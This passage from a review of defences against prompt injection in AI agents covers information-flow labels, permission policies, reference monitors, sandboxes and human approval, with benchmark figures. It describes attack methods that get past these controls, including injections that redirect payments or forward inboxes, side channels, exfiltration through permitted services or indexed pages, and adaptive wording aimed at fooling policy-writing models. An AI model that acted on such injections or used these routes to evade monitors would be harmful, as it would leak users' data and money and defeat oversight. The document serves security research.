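*g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) also look the same to the observer.

If someone replayed the same calls with different secrets, the observer would see no difference. This rules out direct flows, such as a secret copied into a public message.

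The comparison keeps the calls fixed, so it doesn't cover what an observer can infer from which calls the agent made. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to read a private test result and book a clinic appointment if it is positive. The booking contains none of the result's text, but anyone who sees it can guess that the result was positive. If an observer can distinguish *n* sequences of calls, the choice of sequence reveals at most log₂ *n* bits per run. In this example the limit is one bit, which is enough to reveal whether the result was positive.

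Noninterference, a stronger property, would also cover these indirect flows, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents. To enforce it, the software would essentially have to block any call with publicly visible effects once a tool might have read a secret. For example, an assistant that had opened one confidential email could no longer reply to anyone outside the company.

Explicit secrecy also leaves out side channels, which reveal information through a system's behaviour, such as the duration of a call or the size of a message. CaMeL attaches similar labels to the values in its programs. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% without the defence, with no successful injections within its threat model. Its developers also demonstrated two side channels against it, one in which visible behaviour depended indirectly on a secret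 and one in which an attacker caused an error that leaked information.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They treated a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Their policies were looser than the basic ones above. The check on consequential actions ignored the arguments' labels, so it wouldn't have caught the stranger's address. Most messaging tools could run if either the recipients were permitted readers or the decision to send was trusted.

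With GPT-4o and no policy checks, a fixed attack succeeded 152 times against the basic planner and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks, it never succeeded against either. The researchers made these counts themselves, excluding attacks that they thought AgentDojo had scored wrongly or that their policies allowed. They excluded, for example, injections that made the assistant recommend a particular place to the user, so the count of zero covers forbidden actions and leaks but not false answers.

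The software refuses a forbidden call no matter how persuasive the planted text is, so it is more informative to look at how much useful work remained possible. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, as a simple average over the four environments.

| Planner | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, with checks | o1, no checks | o1, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.3% | 41.9% | 84.0% | 44.4% |
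| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed more tasks than a basic planner under the same checks, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 points with o1. Compared with an unprotected agent, FIDES completed 34 points fewer with GPT-4o and 23 points fewer with o1, which is more than the "modest loss" described in the paper's conclusion.

The loss in task completion varied between environments. In banking, many tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to stop. FIDES with GPT-4o completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected agent. In travel, many tools could run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding that text in variables brought little benefit, and the model sometimes used the variables wrongly. The basic planner with checks completed 73% of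 the travel tasks, while FIDES completed 41%. With o1, which handled variables better, the gap narrowed to 75% against 68%.

Labels can't check whether an agent is guessing. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. The description of the suspicious transaction was hidden in a variable that the agent never opened. The agent decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. The call was permitted because only trusted amounts and dates had influenced it.

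The tested version of FIDES did not include constrained decoding, so these results don't show how much typed yes-or-no answers would help with data-dependent tasks.

### Planning with fewer interruptions

When a call is blocked, the software can ask a person to approve it instead of ending the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a February 2026 follow-up by Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, argues that researchers should therefore measure the downsides of labels differently. Earlier tests compared a protected agent that could never ask for help with an unprotected agent that could do anything without asking. Many real products, such as coding agents, already request approval before consequential actions. Labels can reduce those requests because a person has to decide only about calls that break a policy.

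They measure the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* approvals. With *k* = 0, the agent works entirely alone. They also built an agent, Prudentia, that runs on top of FIDES and differs from it in three main ways:

- The planner knows the policy for each tool and the label of its own input, so it can avoid calls that the software would block.
- Before opening a variable, it must explain why this is necessary and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.
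- It can ask a person to endorse untrusted data, which means relabelling the data as trusted.

Endorsement saves effort when many actions depend on one text. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, a person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. The planner can open the email without endorsement if it is only using it to answer a question, because no consequential call will follow.

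With GPT-5, the four agents performed as follows on AgentDojo. The last column is the total number of approvals across all completed tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Completed alone | Completed with approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
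| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks alone as the basic agent did with 52 approvals. But the improvement depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks alone and needed 23.8 approvals, while FIDES completed 50.3% alone and needed 7.8. Prudentia also cost more on GPT-4o, the only model with a cost estimate, at about 4 to 6 cents per task, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with label checks.

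Kolluri and colleagues also ran Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which injections appear on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. Between 15% and 61% of attacks at least diverted the basic agent, depending on the model and site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the benchmark's only user tasks are upvoting a post and commenting on one, and the agent can do both without reading any untrusted text. The result is therefore good evidence for data-independent browsing but weak evidence for tasks where the page's content matters.

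The tests had no human participants; the researchers assumed that a person would approve every legitimate request and stop every harmful one. Endorsement relies more on that assumption than approving calls one by one does. If the email with ten tasks also contains an injection, a person who endorses the email without noticing the injection makes both trusted, and the software will no longer require approval for the calls that follow from the injection.

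### Who assigns the labels?

Every guarantee described so far assumes that the labels are correct when data enter the system. Narisetty and colleagues regard this initial labeling as the foundation of the approach, and found it poorly specified in every system they surveyed. A developer has to decide which email headers are reliable, which parts of a web page came from strangers, and what to do with text from another agent.

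Developers will forget to label some sources, so the default label matters. The version of FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Unlabelled documents cause the same fail-open problem in a retrieval store. If a developer adds a web search tool and forgets to label it, an injection on a web page can trigger any call that a trusted request could. Microsoft is considering a stricter default that would treat unlabelled data as untrusted.

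Microsoft worked with GitHub to label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. This rule is reasonable but can be too simple. If an employee copies a stranger's bug report into a private repository, any text planted in the report would count as trusted. A label can also stay strict for too long. In Agent Framework, once an untrusted issue enters the conversation, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes the issue or keeps its text in a variable.

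Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document to "trusted" after an injection classifier has passed it. This would let more tasks finish, but the guarantee would be only as reliable as the classifier. Adaptive attacks beat most of the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues tested.

Users of Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, can switch on experimental support for these labels. This support doesn't yet cover all of GitHub's own tools or servers from other providers. For those, Microsoft has published a gateway that labels their results, but someone still has to write the labelling function and choose a policy for each tool.

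### PACE

FIDES and Prudentia both trust tool descriptions, which Invariant Labs showed an attacker can poison. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) assumes instead that an attacker may have written the descriptions too. It also explains why reviewing a tool before installation may not be enough. Two mail tools could have identical code that sends whatever text the model supplies, but one description tells the model to use a fixed template and the other tells it to include a password. A review of the code can't distinguish them. The difference appears only when the model requests a call, so PACE decides then whether to allow it.

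1. The software freezes the proposed call so that its arguments can't change during the check.
2. It adds the call to a graph that records where each argument came from and which earlier results it depends on.
3. It looks for paths in this graph from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect, and for a way to cut them. In practice, this usually means blocking the call.
4. Separately, it checks whether the user's request authorised the call's effects. It derives this authority from the request alone, including limits on resources, arguments and spending, so text written by the model can't extend it.
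5. It runs, changes or refuses the call and records the result for the next check.

The graph has gaps because the software may lose track of where text came from when the model rewrites a secret in its own words. The software can recognise some encoded copies of a secret, but not paraphrases, translations or secrets split into pieces.

Li and colleagues' strongest guarantee is that untrusted data can't reach a harmful effect. They prove it for a version of their system that runs a call only if the dangerous paths are cut, but they tested a more permissive version, which can restore a call that the path check blocked if the user's request authorised its effects. The proof therefore doesn't cover every call in the experiments.

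In the main tests on AgentDojo, the permissive version stopped most attacks with little loss of usefulness. The attack figures are for the most successful group of attacks on each model.

| Model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, PACE | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
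| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0% | 62.6% | 59.7% |

Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons. Its highest rate in the main results was 30.8%, for GPT-5.6 Luna on InjecAgent, where attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded 50.5% of the time.

The comparisons with rival systems are less reliable. On WASP, attacks succeeded 24% to 40% of the time against the version of FIDES used in the PACE tests, compared with 5% to 19% against unprotected agents. Kolluri and colleagues had found that Prudentia stopped every attack on the same benchmark and that FIDES performed much like it. The two versions of FIDES probably used different labels or policies, so the PACE figures shouldn't count as evidence that FIDES fails on web pages.

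Li and colleagues also switched the checks on and off on a smaller set of cases with Qwen-3.8-27B. The AgentDojo results show how much each one contributed:

| Checks | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Paths only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Authority only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Complete system | 0% | 67.2% |

The path check, the part closest to data labels, stopped every attack but also most legitimate work. The authority check also stopped every attack and left the agent far more useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they found no security benefit unique to the complete system. On the smaller set's AgentDyn tasks, the complete system cut task completion from 66.7% to 33.3%. On the full AgentDyn benchmark, the same model's completion fell only from 63.4% to 60.5%, so the loss depends heavily on which tasks the agent receives.

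PACE also underwent a small adaptive test, in which an automated search had up to 50 attempts at each of 30 attack goals. The search reached 21 goals on the unprotected agent and none with PACE, which puts the 95% upper limit on its success rate against PACE at about 11%. All 30 goals lay outside what the user's request had authorised, so the test didn't cover attacks that stay within that authority, such as changing the contents of an email the user asked the agent to send.

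## What do permission rules, sandboxes and human approval add?

Permission rules, like PACE's authority check, limit an agent to what the user's request requires. They list the tool calls that a task needs, and software outside the model blocks all others.

This software is a reference monitor, a concept from a 1972 report that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force. Narisetty and colleagues use his three requirements as a checklist for agents:

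- Always invoked: every action has to pass through the monitor. If an agent can also leak data by displaying an image, a monitor on its email tool won't stop the leak.
- Tamperproof: an attacker must have no way to change the monitor or its rules. Rules that exist only in the model's prompt fail this requirement, because planted text can persuade the model to ignore them.
- Small enough to verify: people must be able to check that the monitor works correctly. A short program that compares a recipient with a list can meet this requirement. A language model can't, because nobody can test it on every text it might read.

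Permission rules should follow least privilege, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, which gives a program only the rights its current task needs. An email assistant that summarises messages needs to read mail but not send it. The next request may be to write a reply, so the assistant's rights have to change with the task, because a fixed list broad enough for every request would stop few attacks.

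### A policy for a banking assistant

Suppose a user tells a banking assistant, "Pay BillPay up to €100 for my electricity, then tell me my balance." The policy below uses the kind of rule that Shi, He and colleagues proposed in *Progent* (2025).

| Tool | Rule | Condition on the arguments | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_balance` | Allow | None | Written for this request |
| `send_money` | Allow | Recipient is BillPay, and amount is at most €100 | Written for this request |
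| `update_password` | Forbid | None | The bank, for all requests |
| Any other call | Refuse | None | Default |

The monitor checks the bank's own rules first, and no later rule can override them. It then looks for a matching rule written for the request, and blocks the call if it finds none. It allows an €80 payment to BillPay, but blocks a €5,000 payment to BillPay or a payment to another account, because no rule matches either one. It also blocks a standing order, because no rule covers that tool.

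After a refusal, the monitor can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the model can try something else. Shi and colleagues chose the error message for their tests because it lets the agent finish the user's task after the monitor blocks an attack.

This policy doesn't limit the number of payments, so an injection could make the agent pay BillPay €100 several times without breaking the rule.

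### How Progent writes and updates its rules

Nobody could write a policy by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model write the first one from the request and the list of tools. At that point, the model hasn't read any untrusted text. Some requests need more rights later, as in this example from the paper, in which a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

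1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy-writing model proposes rules that let the agent read the emails, look up the user's Slack name and post a message.
3. The lookup returns the name, and the model proposes to restrict messages to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outside address. If this also fools the policy-writing model, it proposes a rule that allows the agent to send email.

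Ordinary software then sorts these proposals. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and otherwise it is an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, checks whether *P*′ allows any call that *P* does not. Lowering the payment limit from €100 to €50 is a narrowing. Raising it to €200 is an expansion, because the agent could then pay €150.

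Progent automatically applies policy changes that narrow the agent's rights and requires approval for changes that expand them. Between approvals, those rights can only shrink, whatever the policy-writing model has read. But steps 2 and 4 both expand the agent's rights, and the solver can't distinguish step 2, which serves the user, from step 4, which serves an attacker, so the approver has to.

With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept the agent about as useful as before. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions to imitate a careless user. When they kept the first policy unchanged, the rate was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything untrusted. No attack succeeded when a reviewer rejected every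 unsafe rule, as the researchers assumed a careful user would. Only 6% of the policy updates needed approval.

Two choices made the test easier. Shi and colleagues allowed harmless read-only tools in advance, and they left out two injection tasks that only steer the agent towards a particular hotel. Progent doesn't cover such attacks, because in them the agent makes only calls that its task permits.

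### Retests of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They also wrote an adaptive attack that described the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, so that the policy writer would allow it. The table gives averages over three runs, and the task figures come from runs with the fixed attack.

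| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent reduced attack success about sixfold, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and the system made about 15 times as many model calls. In Workspace, Progent halved the number of completed tasks and did not improve security, because the small model did not follow the injections there even without Progent.

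The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, probably because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one hand-written version of the adaptive attack, on eight user tasks per environment, and left out the travel environment because the model got stuck in long loops. They work for LaunchSafe, a firm that builds security tools of this type, so they have a commercial interest in a good result, but they report the drawbacks openly and describe the test as preliminary.

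Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, ran a harder test of Progent, using injections that an automated search had optimised against it. With GPT-4o-mini in three AgentDojo environments, the average success rate against Progent was 6.7% for the fixed attack and 11.6% for the optimised ones. Without a defence, the optimised injections succeeded 42% of the time. Optimisation helped the attacker, but much less than it did against most of the classifiers and trained models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The comparison between the two papers is rough because they used different searches and models.

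The loss of useful work is a bigger problem. On AgentDyn, Progent prevented GPT-4o from completing most of the tasks it could otherwise complete, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completion rate also fell, from 60.0% to 13.3%. Li and colleagues found that the policy-writing model had trouble assigning the right permissions across AgentDyn's larger sets of tools. Its mistakes accumulated until the rules blocked nearly every useful tool.

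A rough calculation helps separate the effect of longer tasks from the effect of worse rules. An average AgentDyn task takes 7.1 steps. Suppose each step has an independent chance *s* of getting past the rules, and one wrong refusal ruins the task. GPT-4o kept about 13% of its completed tasks, so

*s*^7.1 ≈ 0.13, which gives *s* ≈ 0.75.

AgentDojo tasks average 3.5 steps, so the same error rate would leave only 36% of them unaffected. Shi and colleagues saw almost no loss on AgentDojo, so longer tasks alone can't explain the result. The rules must also have been wrong more often at each step.

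Completion rates also vary when the same defence is retested. Li and colleagues measured a rate of zero for CaMeL on AgentDyn with every model they tried, but *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) measured 25.3% and 49.4% with two other models. The set-ups differed, so the zero rate may not apply to CaMeL in general.

### An allowed tool with an attacker's argument

Suppose the user asks the banking assistant to pay a bill stored in a file but doesn't name the recipient. Nobody can write the account number into the rule in advance. If a stranger's message supplies another account, the agent will still call the right tool with the right amount, but with the wrong recipient. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking.

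For each permission, ToolFence specifies where every sensitive argument must come from and how many times the permission can be used. For the bill, the recipient has to come from the named file, and the agent may pay once. The monitor refuses a second payment or an account number from a different message. If the agent needs a permission that the first plan lacks, a separate model reviews the request and may grant it. The source check doesn't verify the file itself, so ToolFence would still let the agent pay a fraudster who wrote the bill.

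On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded in 21.2% of cases without a defence and in none with ToolFence. When there was no attack, the agent completed 64.3% of tasks with ToolFence and 66.3% without it. On another benchmark, ASB, ToolFence lowered attack success from 45.4% to 5.1% with Llama 3.3 70B. Removing only the argument check raised the rate to 24.0%.

In a separate test, ToolFence let through five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task in which the user's own request contained the attacker's account number, described as a new landlord's. Of the blocked calls, 113 tried to reuse a permission that had already been used up. The limit on uses was the only check that stopped these, though the researchers had constructed them for the test.

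ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps. Under ToolFence, 29.4% of attacks succeeded with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama, compared with 76.3% and 82.1% without a defence. The attacker spreads the planted text over several records so that the harmful action looks like a necessary part of the task. The reviewing model then sometimes grants an overly broad permission.

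A value from a trusted source can still be wrong. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a summary to her manager. The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory, and a check on the source accepts it. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also compares recipients, file paths and similar arguments with what the user's request authorised.

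In a test with 200 synthetic attacks, 50.5% succeeded when only sources were checked. Adding the comparison with the user's request lowered this to 24.0%, and stricter rules, mainly for database queries, lowered it to 12.0%. The 24 attacks that still succeeded all changed the content of an email, calendar event or file, not its destination, so an attacker could still put a phishing message into an email to the right person.

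The conditions favoured IntentFlow because Ameur and colleagues supplied a correct record of what the user had authorised, marked the planted documents, and specified which arguments were sensitive. When the software had to identify the sensitive arguments itself, it missed 25.9% of them.

Lim and colleagues avoid some of this guesswork by using the structure of tool results. An email has a separate field for the sender, while an injection usually sits in the body. Their system, SPILLWAY, accepts a recipient if the user named it, or if a read-only tool returned it in a field meant for identities and the same value doesn't appear in free text. Fixed rules and a model that reviews refusals recover some of the legitimate calls that these checks block.

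In 2,847 attacked AgentDojo cases with three models, the fixed attack never sent anything to an unauthorised target. Injections from PISmith, the automated attacker described earlier, succeeded in 0.6% of cases on average. However, none of the attacks were optimised against SPILLWAY.

An attacker can also exploit the sender field by emailing the assistant from an address they control. A reply containing private data could then pass the address check. Lim and colleagues tested 126 cases in which the attacker was the sender. Only one attack worked without a defence, and SPILLWAY stopped it, so the result is weak evidence that SPILLWAY protects against such attacks.

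An email address may be harmless as a contact detail but dangerous in an instruction to forward a report to it. SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, records this difference. If a value first appears in an instruction in untrusted text, the agent can't use it as a recipient unless the user's request independently supports it. This restriction still applies if the same value later appears in ordinary data.

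Attacks succeeded in at most 0.63% of cases in SARA's main tests. Removing the final check on arguments raised the rate with GPT-4o-mini from 0.06% to 2.49% on AgentDojo and from 0.17% to 2.73% on AgentDyn. SARA roughly doubled the number of input tokens in those tests. When there was no attack, it also lowered the share of tasks completed by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark.

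### Limiting the damage from a fooled agent

A developer also has to plan for attacks that get past these checks. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. It notes that an injection may do little harm in a tightly restricted agent, while the same injection could make an agent with broad access to files and stored credentials leak data or change other systems.

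| Control | What it contains | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Damage to files and programs outside an isolated environment | Misuse of anything inside it or connected to it |
| Short-lived credential | Use of a stolen key after it expires | Any misuse before then |
| Limit on outward connections | Direct transfer of data to an attacker's server | Leaks through a permitted service |

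A sandbox is an isolated environment that contains only the files and programs a task needs. If a coding agent follows an injected instruction to erase the user's files, it can erase only the copies in the sandbox. The protection is weaker if the sandbox gives the agent write access to the user's real folders or a login for another service. Harmful code can also leave the sandbox as part of the finished work and run later on the user's computer.

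Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use stolen access, for example to an hour instead of 90 days. But a program can copy a mailbox in minutes, so the key should also cover only the data that the task needs. Keeping the key in the software that runs the tool, where the model can't read it, is safer still.

The Frontier Model Forum describes two other ways to limit access. Users can give an agent one-time access to sensitive information, or run it in a "logged out" mode without their credentials. The logged-out mode works for an agent that compares public prices, but not for one that reads the user's mail.

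Limits on outbound connections matter most for preventing data theft. The strictest form blocks every address except those on a short list. The list has to exclude services that forward requests to other sites, because the EchoLeak attack sent data out through a permitted Microsoft service.

Some developers instead stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already in a public index. An attacker's address with the user's data added to it normally won't be in the index, so this should stop a leak like ShadowLeak's. But an attacker with ten indexed pages, one for each digit, could still learn a door code by having the agent open the pages in the order of the code's digits.

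### When does human approval help?

A person can sometimes judge whether a new permission serves the user's request, which Progent's solver can't do. Approval requests work best when they are rare, name the exact action, and concern something the person can check independently. For example, someone paying a supplier can call a known number to confirm a new account. Approval requests help much less when they leave out the dangerous part, as Cursor's dialogue box did with the stolen login key.

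Frequent requests may also make people less careful. Li, Cao and Xiao, citing Anthropic's work on its coding agent, Claude Code, report that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most requests are legitimate. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9% of them, almost the same rate as a user who approves every request without reading it.

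The share of malicious requests that people reject would be a better measure. The tests of Progent, Prudentia and IntentFlow don't measure this, because the researchers assumed a careful user would always decide correctly.

That assumption can determine the result. One version of IntentFlow asks the user to confirm doubtful calls. Ameur and colleagues tested this version with 50 attacks that used trusted but wrong values, and none succeeded. But it had referred 40 of the 50 to the imaginary user, and a real user who approved everything would have let all 40 through, a success rate of 80%. Progent depended much less on its approver, since the fixed attack succeeded only 1.0% of the time even when the approver accepted every expansion. Approval is therefore safer as a backup for strict rules than as the main defence.

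Some tasks, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one, still rely on human approval because they require acting on untrusted text. A rule that keeps untrusted text from influencing any action would block the task, while a rule that permits the action would let through whatever the email's sender wrote. CaMeL and another system, RTBAS, therefore ask the user to decide. Narisetty and colleagues consider these tasks the deepest open problem in the field because nobody has a principled way to tell which of them can be made secure.

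Asking the user can also help an agent complete many more legitimate tasks. Ameur and colleagues tried 30 legitimate requests that involved a network address, some of which the software couldn't resolve. IntentFlow completed 46.7% of the requests alone and 93.3% when it could ask a user who always answered correctly. Agents in the AgentDyn tests were told to finish without asking for confirmation, so their low completion rates don't show how well a restricted agent would work with a person available.

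### Industry and government guidance

The Frontier Model Forum's brief, published on 3 June 2026, recommends fixed limits on tools and actions, enforced outside the model. It advises developers to use classifiers in addition to these limits, but not to rely on detection alone. For higher-risk uses, it describes a ban on combining all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. It also suggests that users confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, and that developers use a sandbox to test tools from outside a vetted directory before giving them real data.

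The brief warns that human approval may create an "illusion of oversight" when people click through requests, and that nobody can practically review every output when many agents work in parallel. It summarizes current practice and doesn't measure how well the recommended controls work together.

Government guidance largely extends older security principles to agents. The Frontier Model Forum considers several frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency, still relevant to the systems around a model. One of them, SP 800-53, is a general catalogue of security controls that includes least privilege and the reference monitor. In a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C also recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model.

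These principles don't settle how an agent's permissions should change during a task, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as an open research question. Granting each permission only when a task needs it, and revoking it straight afterwards, would leave less for an attacker to misuse. But an assistant that updates a calendar from the inbox every day would then need the same permissions granted again each time.
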